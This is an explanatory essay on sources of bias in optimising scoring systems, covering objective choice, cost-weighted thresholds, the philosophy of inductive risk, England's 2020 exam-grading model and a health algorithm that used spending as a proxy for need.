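# Why AI systems are not neutral optimisers: sources of bias and the limits of fairness claims

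## What it would mean for an optimising system to be neutral

Banks, courts, employers and welfare offices use computer systems to score people. These systems estimate, for example, how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or a defendant is to miss a court date, and an official acts on the estimate. Most work by optimisation, in which a computer searches many possible rules for the one that makes a chosen quantity as large or as small as possible. Search engines, advertising exchanges and chatbots use the same technique.

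Because an optimising system picks a rule by calculation and applies it to everybody, people often describe its results as neutral or objective. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) traces this belief to the early decades of the digital age, when engineers judged a system by a single accuracy figure and assumed that an algorithm trained to maximise a mathematical objective would act as "an objective arbiter of quality". Ferrara rejects this assumption.

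### From a goal to a decision

Modern optimisation grew out of military logistics. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician at the Pentagon, was planning air force operations with far too many feasible plans for anyone to compare. As Phil Tinline recounts in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, Dantzig had little patience with commanders who claimed to have weighed all the alternatives. He devised the simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan once someone has written the goal as a formula. This formula, called the objective function, defines the quantity that a system's builders want it to maximise or minimise. Dantzig recalled that applying the method to industrial and economic planning required little more than renaming the rows and columns.

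*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) divides an optimisation problem into its objective, the decision variables that the computer may adjust, and the constraints that it must respect. For example, in fitting a straight line to data points, the decision variables are the line's slope and intercept, there are no constraints, and the objective is to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points. Machine learning often solves the same kind of problem with many more variables.

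Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications for a benefit. Some contain mistakes that would lead to an overpayment, but the office cannot check every application by hand. Its goal is to pay people what they are owed and no more. A computer cannot maximise that goal directly, so the staff use the recorded result of a later check as a stand-in. They gather n past applications with known results, and write y = 1 where the check found an overpayment and y = 0 where it did not. Each application also has inputs, x, such as income, household size and recent changes of address.

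The model is a formula, s(x), that turns the inputs into a score between 0 and 1. It contains adjustable numbers, and fitting the model means choosing those numbers so as to minimise the average squared error over the past cases:

(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − s(xᵢ))²

With enough good data and a flexible enough formula, the score comes close to the probability that an application with those inputs contains an overpayment. The office then sets a threshold, say 0.2, and sends every application that scores above it to an investigator. The applicant waits for the money in the meantime.

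By this point the office has made many decisions without calculation. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists the overall goal, the population and the range of possible actions among the choices that technical work on fairness usually takes as given. In the example, the system covers only people who apply, so it leaves out anyone the form put off. The possible actions are checking an application or paying it, and do not include ringing the applicant to help with the form.

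### The table of outcomes

Suppose the office tests its system by checking all 1,000 applications, whatever their scores. (Normally, it would learn the truth only about the applications it investigated.) It can then sort the applications into four groups.

| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 70 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 250 |
| **Not flagged** | 30 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 750 |
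| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Most of the statistical argument about fairness uses a handful of rates that come from a table like this one.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applications with an overpayment | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Selection rate | Share of all applications flagged | 250 / 1,000 | 25% |
| False positive rate | Among applications without an overpayment, the share wrongly flagged | 180 / 900 | 20% |
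| False negative rate | Among applications with an overpayment, the share missed | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | Among flagged applications, the share with an overpayment | 70 / 250 | 28% |

The same errors can produce very different percentages, depending on the denominator. The system flagged 180 people whose applications were in order. They make up 20% of everyone whose application was in order, and 72% of everyone flagged. By the standard definition, which Mitchell and colleagues give, the false positive rate is 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly defines it as a share of the people flagged, which would make it 72%. Both percentages are correct descriptions of the 180 people, but the office's press officer will prefer the lower one and a claimant's lawyer the higher one.

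The system classifies 790 of the 1,000 applications correctly. A system that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly but be useless to the office, so the office must care about more than the share of correct answers.

### Two meanings of bias

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, as systematic deviation from some norm. What counts as bias therefore depends on the norm. In statistics the norm is the truth, and a biased estimate is one that errs systematically, for instance by being consistently too high. In ordinary speech the norm is moral, and a biased system is one that puts some people at a disadvantage without good reason. Definitions often combine the two. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, lists "unjust" and "inaccurate" together.

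Each can occur without the other. Suppose the welfare office's model overstates every applicant's risk by exactly 0.05, which is a systematic error. If the office has the staff for 250 checks and checks the applicants with the 250 highest scores, it will check the same people as it would with a perfect model, so the error harms no one.

Fazelpour and Danks describe the opposite case, in which a university predicts students' success from the records of earlier students. If racism at the university has held minority students back, the records will accurately show that those students did worse, and a model that fits the records well will predict the same for the next intake. This need not involve any statistical error. If the university then rejects applicants because of the predictions, it harms them on the basis of results that its own conduct produced. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal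 bias, and add that even a perfect measure of crime would contain it, because crime rates depend in part on how a society defines crime. A developer who proves that a model has no systematic error has therefore ruled out only statistical bias.

### Neutrality of procedure, aim and effect

"Neutral" is as hard to define as "bias", and political philosophers have worked on it for longer. They asked whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' different ideas of a good life. John Rawls, whose *Political Liberalism* (1993) is the usual point of reference, distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes his formula for neutrality of aim, that the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole view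 of what is right and good. Rawls thought that his theory of justice was neutral in aim, though not in procedure or effect.

The distinction also applies to scoring systems, with a small adjustment. A system is neutral in procedure if it applies the same rule to everyone. Rawls was more concerned with how a procedure could be justified, but applying the same rule is the part that software can deliver. A system is neutral in aim if it is not intended to favour anyone, and neutral in effect if it does not in fact favour anyone.

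A system can be neutral in procedure and aim but not in effect. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) gives an example that involves hardly any technology. In the 2020/21 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned children who were learning online to virtual classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet were left without one. As a result, children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. The same rule applied to every child, and there is no sign that anyone meant to hold back Chinese-Canadian children. Stinson also recalls supervising an exam for a huge mathematics course, in the room for the last alphabetical section, where nearly all of the roughly 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The sorting disadvantaged nobody there, because the room had the same desks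 and lighting as the others, whereas in Toronto it determined which children had to wait for a teacher when there were too few.

The welfare office can land in the same position. Divide its 1,000 applicants by place of birth, which is not among the model's inputs:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | 200 |
| With an overpayment (base rate) | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
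| Rightly flagged | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 108 of 720 (15%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |

Applicants born abroad and those born in the country make mistakes equally often, and the system catches those mistakes equally often. Yet among applicants whose forms are in order, those born abroad are more than two and a half times as likely to have the payment held up. The cause might be that most of the past cases came from people born in the country, among whom frequent changes of address went with mistakes on the form. People born abroad move more often for work, and their changes of address are only weakly related to mistakes, but the formula adds the same amount to their scores.

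Defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, report that Rawls thought it impossible to achieve. Any government's laws will help some ways of life to thrive and cause others to decline. But neutral intentions alone are a weak test of neutrality. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, imagines legislators who give one religion official status only because they expect this to strengthen public trust in the state, with no view on whether the religion is true. The policy is plainly not neutral between religions, even though its aim is. Intentions are also hard to establish. Fisher and colleagues observe that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent, and that the consequences of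 an action are uncertain too.

A welfare office can measure the consequences of its decisions more easily than a legislature can. It makes one kind of decision repeatedly and can count who gets flagged, though it may have to run extra checks to find out who was flagged wrongly. The counts will probably show a gap between groups, and reporting the size of that gap gives more information than calling the system neutral or biased. Joseph Raz, a critic of the neutral state, wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build on that remark in their work on the political leanings of chatbots.

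### The argument for neutrality

People who call these systems neutral seldom spell out why. Stinson reports a short version from online disputes: algorithms are mathematics, mathematics is objective, so algorithms are morally neutral. A study of lending algorithms in low- and middle-income countries, *Mindsets and Management* (2025), describes a related belief in the industry, that technology will be fair if people leave it alone. Lenders there used "gender blind" models, and women, who were the better repayers, still did not get similar loans. A fuller version of the argument would run like this:

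1. The rule is the same for everyone.
2. The machine has no motives, so it cannot mean to favour anybody.
3. The data are facts about what happened.
4. The optimum is the best answer that those facts allow.
5. Therefore the result is neutral.

Some mathematics supports this argument. Suppose that the scores are close to the true probabilities, that each decision can be judged separately, and that a given mistake is equally bad whoever suffers it. Under assumptions like these, Mitchell and colleagues explain, a single threshold for everyone gives the best result both overall and within each group. An office that could show that the assumptions held would have a serious reply to its critics.

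The disagreement is also partly about what "algorithm" means. Stinson agrees that it is silly to call an algorithm biased if the word means only a piece of mathematics. The dispute worth having is about whether a set of rules can be biased when someone applies it to a particular task.

The first two premises prove less about such rules than they seem to. Applying the same rule to every case makes the procedure neutral. Having no motives makes the machine neutral in its aims, though the people who commissioned it have aims of their own. Neither guarantees neutral effects, as the Toronto schools found. The case for neutrality therefore depends on the third and fourth premises, and most known sources of bias bear on one or the other.

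The choice of objective function puts the fourth premise in question, because an optimum is best only by the measure somebody chose. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) illustrates this with software that forecasts where crime will occur. If the forecasts included the value of the damage as well as the type and place of past crimes, they would mainly pick out business districts and financial centres. Fazelpour and Danks argue more generally against what they call the neutrality thesis, the view that an algorithm, like a hammer, has no values in it until someone uses it. They reply that algorithms differ from hammers because developers almost always optimise them for some standard of success, and different values would nearly always have led to a different objective function.

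The third premise can fail in several ways. What an office records may differ from what it wants to know. For example, it may record the overpayments that a check found, not all those that occurred. The past cases may represent some groups poorly, or they may accurately reflect an injustice. Once a system is running, its outputs can change the data its owners later use to retrain or judge it, which is called a feedback loop. Some of these problems also affect the first premise. An input such as a change of address can carry information about where a person was born, so a single rule for everyone may work much like separate rules for people born in different places.

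One can reject the third premise and keep the rest. In June 2020 a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, responded to complaints by saying that such systems "are biased when data is biased". He said the program had trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same program trained in Senegal would make everyone look African. On this view the solution is better data, and the optimisation itself is not a source of bias. Stinson's counterexample is the Toronto class list, where the surnames were already correct, so better data would not have removed the bias.

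## Choosing what to maximise and what each error costs

The welfare office in the example chose to minimise squared error and to investigate everyone who scored above 0.2. Neither choice came from the data, and better data would not determine what the office should aim for. Optimisation begins after somebody has chosen a goal, as the statistician Tian Zheng writes in *The Gravity of Optimization* (2026). If nobody examines that goal, Zheng adds, the system will inherit one from the market, the institution or whatever is easiest to measure.

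### What goes into an objective

Somebody has to decide whose outcomes count. Laufer and colleagues imagine a board of directors deciding how to use a company's earnings. A board with no union members might care most about investors and pay a dividend, while one with union members might spend more on wages. Each could truthfully call its decision optimal. The welfare office's accounts record overpayments but not the weeks an honest applicant spends waiting, so an objective built from those accounts would give the waiting no weight.

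The office also has to decide how to add up outcomes. Suppose one application has a 30% chance of a £100 overpayment and another has a 10% chance of a £1,000 overpayment. An office that wants to catch as many mistakes as possible will check the first, while one that wants to save money will check the second, because its expected loss is £100 rather than £30. A total also doesn't show how waiting is distributed. Suppose one procedure makes 100 households wait a week each and another makes ten households wait nine weeks each. The second has the lower total, at 90 weeks against 100, so an office that minimised total waiting would choose it and leave ten households without the money for nine weeks.

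A value can enter the problem as a goal or as a constraint. An optimiser maximises a goal but only has to satisfy a constraint. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a property developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a new tower. The most profitable plan will probably include only the minimum number. They also compare two ways to run a city's transport. A private company might maximise profit, subject to a contract that requires some service to poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency might maximise access, subject to a budget. Both take access and money into account, yet they could end up with very different bus maps. The opposite mistake is to treat a value as the only goal when it should be a constraint. If carmakers maximised safety alone, for example, their cars would never be driven.

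Some values never enter the formula that a system optimises. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The people who wrote the formula may not have known about the conditions, or may have known and left them out. The formula would look the same in both cases, so an outsider cannot tell carelessness from malice by reading it.

Laufer and colleagues class these examples under two of the six problems they identify, misspecified values and neglect of the other people involved. The remaining four can spoil an optimisation even when its goal is sound:

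- **Badly drawn decisions.** A transport authority might first decide how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and then set the toll, although each choice affects the other.
- **Mismeasurement.** Harry Markowitz's method for choosing investments often did worse in practice than splitting the money equally. The assets with the highest estimated returns also tended to have the largest errors in those estimates, so the method put too much money into them. A proxy target, such as health spending for illness, causes a related problem.
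- **Faulty solution steps.** Many problems are too hard to solve exactly, so engineers solve an easier version or accept an approximate answer. They may still call the result optimal, without saying how far it could be from the true optimum.
- **"Optimal" as a justification.** Swapping "minimise" for "maximise" turns the worst plan into the optimal one. With a suitable objective and a short enough list of options, any decision can be the optimum of something.

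### Whether one number is enough

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, go further and argue that no single number should be the sole goal of a system that deals with people. People disagree about what is valuable, and no formula will settle the disagreement. Kloumann and Tygert compare the problem to medicine. A doctor looks at many test results instead of maximising a single "health score", and may tolerate a poor result on one test to improve another, depending on the patient's history and risks.

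They add a mathematical example in which a statistician has to estimate three or more unrelated averages from noisy data and wants the smallest total squared error. The obvious method is to estimate each average from its own data. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, under standard assumptions, another method has a lower expected total error whatever the true averages are. It lets each estimate depend on the data for the others, even though the averages are unrelated. But it can make the estimate of a particular average worse, so if the averages describe different people, some of them may get less accurate estimates in exchange for a better total.

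Kloumann and Tygert would rather set boundaries, watch what happens and react quickly when something goes wrong, much as courts do, than maximise a single number. They also think constraints usually affect the outcome more than the objective does. They concede that one number may be enough for a simple problem, such as steering a robot vacuum cleaner.

This is a good argument against treating a score as the whole of fairness, but the welfare office still has to make a trade-off. It must either investigate an application or pay it, and any rule for choosing between the two implies a view of which mistake is worse.

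### The threshold rule

That view can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that an application contains an overpayment. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, where the office holds up a correct application, and C_FN the cost of a miss, where it pays out too much. Correct decisions cost nothing.

If the office flags the application, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it pays without checking, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such cases, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The office should therefore flag the application when

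p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the costs gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The table applies these thresholds to six applicants.

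| Applicant | Probability of overpayment | Equal costs (0.5) | Miss four times as costly (0.2) | False alarm four times as costly (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| B | 0.15 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| C | 0.25 | Pay | Flag | Pay |
| D | 0.45 | Pay | Flag | Pay |
| E | 0.60 | Flag | Flag | Pay |
| F | 0.90 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| **Expected false alarms** | | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
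| **Expected misses** | | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The model, the data and the applicants are the same in every column. Applicant C has a 75% chance of having filled in the form correctly, and whether C waits for the money depends only on how bad the office thinks a miss is compared with a false alarm. The rule can also be used to work out that weighting from the threshold. An office that uses a threshold of 0.2 is acting as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has discussed it. Police forces face the same kind of choice when they decide how close a face match must be before officers act on it.

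The formula needs accurate probabilities, which real models may not produce. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of teaching slides from LMU Munich, illustrates this with German credit data. Lending to a bad borrower costs 3 and refusing a good one costs 1, so in theory a bank should lend only when the probability of repayment exceeds 3/4. For one widely used type of model, the threshold with the lowest measured cost was substantially different. The slides therefore recommend trying many thresholds on data held back from training and keeping the one with the lowest cost. This corrects for a flawed model, but a person still has to decide how much each error costs.

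The welfare office would find those numbers hard to supply. A miss costs the public money, while a false alarm harms the applicant, who has no say in how the two are weighed. The mathematical case for a single threshold also doesn't account for the same delay hurting some people more than others. A week without the benefit may be a nuisance to someone with savings but lead to eviction for someone without them.

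### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were arguing about such thresholds long before machine learning. Many scientists hold that moral and social values may guide the choice of a research topic, but should play no part in deciding what the evidence shows. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

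1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compared two factory tests. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before accepting it, but we would accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

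Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Heather Douglas revived the argument from inductive risk in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research, including the choice of methods and the description of data. In *Science and Values*, Ratti and Russo recount one of her examples, a study of whether an air pollutant is toxic. A false positive leads to needless alarm and regulation, while a false negative leaves people breathing something harmful. When scientists set the level of statistical significance, they accept a higher risk of one error to reduce the risk of the other.

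Douglas's argument also starts from a different place. It rests on what scientists owe to other people, and Brown and Stegenga, in *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, set it out in a form that comes to this:

1. If scientists have no duty to consider the predictable consequences of their errors, they are not responsible for their actions as scientists.
2. If they are not responsible for those actions, they do not have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
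3. They do have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
4. So they ought to consider the predictable consequences of their errors.
5. Where those consequences include harm to health, for example, weighing them requires moral or social values, which then have a legitimate role inside science.
6. In the cases that Douglas discusses, the errors clearly do have such consequences.
7. Therefore, in those cases, values have a legitimate role inside science.

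Brown and Stegenga worded the first premise carefully because an earlier reconstruction of the argument showed only that scientists are allowed to consider the consequences, yet concluded that they must. The repaired argument is valid, and both think its premises are true. They still disagree about what follows, because one of them defends a version of value-free science that he believes the argument does not affect.

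In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the argument to software, using the example of a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. If the program switches on the lights in an office, 75% accuracy is annoying but acceptable. If it controls a self-driving car's brakes, its designers should demand near-perfect accuracy. To decide when to stop improving the program, they need to know both how accurate it is and what happens when it is wrong.

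Johnson also makes the more ambitious argument that even apparently technical virtues such as simplicity carry social values. For example, the makers of the sleeping pill Ambien tested it without allowing for differences in how men and women metabolise it. This simpler assumption led to one recommended dose for everyone, and for about twenty years many women took nearly twice as much as they should have. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks this argument is hasty, because engineers often have a reason concerned with truth for preferring a simple model, namely mathematical guarantees that it will predict better on new cases. But Sterkenburg agrees that other considerations always influence such choices. The engineers who built an early network for reading handwritten digits in 1989 chose to minimise squared error, which the evidence did not require, partly because their training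 method could not handle a plain count of mistakes.

### Three ways to keep values out

Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Rudner had already considered this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which could also be mistaken. Jeffrey's supporters answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. The dispute is still open. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments cannot in practice avoid value judgements, because of how they must communicate their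 results.

Jeffrey's reply is partly persuasive when applied to the welfare office's score. The score estimates a probability, so the people who fit it could reasonably say that they had taken no position on how much each kind of mistake matters. But with limited data, the model will be wrong about some cases, and the choice of error measure affects which ones. The reply also covers only the score. As Johnson points out, most systems go on to classify people or trigger a decision, using a threshold that somebody has set.

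A vendor might accept this and say that the values are the customer's. Johnson considers the case of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its manual describes the score as one input to an assessment and leaves interpretation and planning to officials. A judge might use the same score to refuse bail or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble, and a mistake would have very different consequences in each case. The vendor has a fair point about responsibility, but Johnson cites studies in which risk scores influenced judges, often widening the gaps in sentencing, so a vendor can predict that customers will rely on the score. A vendor who labels the top scores "high risk" has also chosen a threshold for them.

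The most ingenious reply is that nobody needs values to settle what the evidence leaves open, because one could always roll a die. The philosopher Gregor Betz suggested this in 2013. P. D. Magnus answered that the decision to roll a die is itself practical and value-driven, like tossing a coin to choose a restaurant because you do not want to spend all lunchtime deciding. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, shows that the two are partly talking past each other, because a choice can involve values in four ways:

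| Sense in which a choice involves values | Does choosing at random avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Values motivated the person to pick that option | Yes, even if values motivated the decision to randomise |
| Values justify the choice | Yes, but only by giving up on justifying it |
| Somebody's values influenced the choice | Not if values led to the decision to randomise |
| The choice affects things that people value | No |

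Suppose the welfare office tosses a coin to choose between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, and gets 0.2. The choice was value-free in one sense, because nobody favoured that number. But applicants C and D will still wait for their money, and if they ask why, the office cannot give them a reason for choosing 0.2. A public body that owes people reasons for its decisions can hardly defend a threshold by saying it was chosen at random.

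These replies narrow the conclusion but don't overturn it. Brown writes in *For Values in Science* that there is now a near consensus among philosophers who work on the subject that value-free science is an untenable ideal, although new defences of it appear regularly. The case against value-freedom is even stronger for a system that acts on its scores, because the threshold is visible.

### England's exam grades in 2020

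On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. According to the *Executive summary* (2020) by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, each student would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam. The exams included GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A levels, which decide most university places at 18. Ofqual had to produce more than five million results.

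Schools sent in a grade for every student in every subject, and ranked the students within each subject. Ofqual did not want to use the teachers' grades as they stood because, as its *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) explained, some schools had been a little optimistic and others much more so. Students from different schools would be competing for the same university places, and using the teachers' grades alone would have favoured students whose schools graded generously. Ofqual also wanted the national spread of grades to stay close to that of earlier years, so that a grade would keep its value. In a *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), it called its statistical model the critical tool for maintaining standards.

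For a large class, the model calculated a distribution of grades from the school's past results in the subject, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, without using the teachers' own grades. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, and this year's class had no better exam record than earlier classes, its best physics student would not get the top grade, however good she was.

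A stable national distribution constrains how many students get each grade, but not which students get it. Ofqual could meet this constraint exactly while giving thousands of students lower grades than they would have earned in an exam.

Other choices also decided who would bear the errors. The model ignored any trend in a school's results, and Ofqual told schools this was because year-to-year changes were too unstable to predict from. That was a sound statistical reason, but leaving trends out disadvantaged students at schools that really were improving. Ofqual relied much more on teachers' grades for small classes because any statistical model is unreliable with very small numbers, as its *Fairness in awarding* (2020) noted. This was also reasonable by itself, but teachers' grades tended to be generous, so it helped students in small classes, which are more common in private schools and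 in less popular subjects.

In Scotland, which used its own model, officials had lowered the results of disadvantaged students at more than double the rate of better-off ones. In a statement about those results, Labour's education spokesperson, Kate Green, had urged the government to make sure that using schools' past results did not entrench inequality in England too (released emails, John Dickens, *Schools Week*, 2021).

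England's A-level results came out on 13 August. Official figures showed that about 39% of grades were lower than those teachers had submitted. The share of A and A* grades, the two highest, rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at state comprehensives. The same rule applied to every school, and nobody had set out to favour private ones. After protests by students, the government and the regulator abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August.

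Students then received either the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The new rule treated a grade that was too low as intolerable and one that was too high as almost harmless. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Students whose teachers had graded strictly now had to compete with students whose teachers had not, the unfairness that Ofqual had built the model to prevent.

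## When the recorded target is not what was wanted

Nobody could check Ofqual's calculated grades against real exam results, because the exams never took place. Most prediction systems do have recorded results to learn from, but these often differ slightly from what the organisation wants to know. For example, a hospital trying to identify who is ill has records of spending on patients, and a court trying to predict who will commit another crime has records of arrests. Spending and arrests are proxy targets, recorded quantities that a model predicts in place of what its users want to know.

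### Construct validity

Social scientists often have to measure constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. A measure has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply this idea to scoring systems and argue that many of these systems' harms come from a mismatch between the construct and the measure. They treat validity as a matter of degree. A good measure should cover the relevant parts of the construct, agree with other sound measures of it, and not track unrelated things.

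A measure should give similar answers when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model that rated him on changes in his pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year, so the scores probably reflected something other than his teaching.

All measures contain some error, but errors that differ between groups are especially damaging. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Anyone who used these profiles to compare men's and women's heights would overestimate the difference, and collecting more profiles would not correct it.

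### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

The problem can be written as

y = t + e_g

where y is the recorded label, t is the true quantity, and e_g is the error for group g. A model that minimises squared error on y will, with enough data, approach the average of t + e_g for people with the same inputs. More data brings it closer to that sum, not to t.

Suppose a health insurer has six patients and four places on a programme of extra care. The town patients get all the care they need, so their error is zero. The rural patients live far from a clinic and get £3,000 less care than they need, so their error is −£3,000. The insurer records what it spends, and its model predicts that spending perfectly.

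| Patient | Care needed | Spending, recorded and predicted | Chosen by predicted spending | Chosen by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | £10,000 | £10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Town 2 | £8,000 | £8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Town 3 | £6,000 | £6,000 | Yes | No |
| Rural 1 | £10,000 | £7,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Rural 2 | £8,000 | £5,000 | No | Yes |
| Rural 3 | £6,000 | £3,000 | No | No |

The third town patient gets a place ahead of the second rural patient, who needs £2,000 more care. At any score, a rural patient needs £3,000 more care than a town patient. This happens even if the model has no data on where patients live, because last year's spending reflects the shortfall.

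### The care-management algorithm

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments, but are too expensive to offer to everyone. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the product as Impact Pro. Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, made it.

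Outside researchers rarely see both how such a system works and what later happened to the people it scored. Obermeyer and colleagues had both for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending for the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

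The algorithm's score predicted almost the same spending for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

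The gap arose because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare and distrust of the health system. They also cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

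The researchers ran a simulation to see how much this affected selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the higher figure to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That overstates the effect of a new label, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues tested new labels separately by training three models in the same way, without using race, and comparing the top 3% of patients under each.

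| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The patients selected under the new label accounted for a smaller share of spending and a larger share of illness.

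### The company's response and later studies

When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated their analysis on its own data, which covered about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

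UnitedHealth publicly welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost well, but that did not answer the criticism. The company also said that the score was only one input and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The hospital's records give this stronger defence little support. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

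New York's regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. It is unclear whether the repaired version ever replaced the original. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, Obermeyer said he did not know which version was on sale (*Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he added that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He wanted developers to state exactly what their products predict, so that nobody could sell a forecast of costs as a measure of "health needs".

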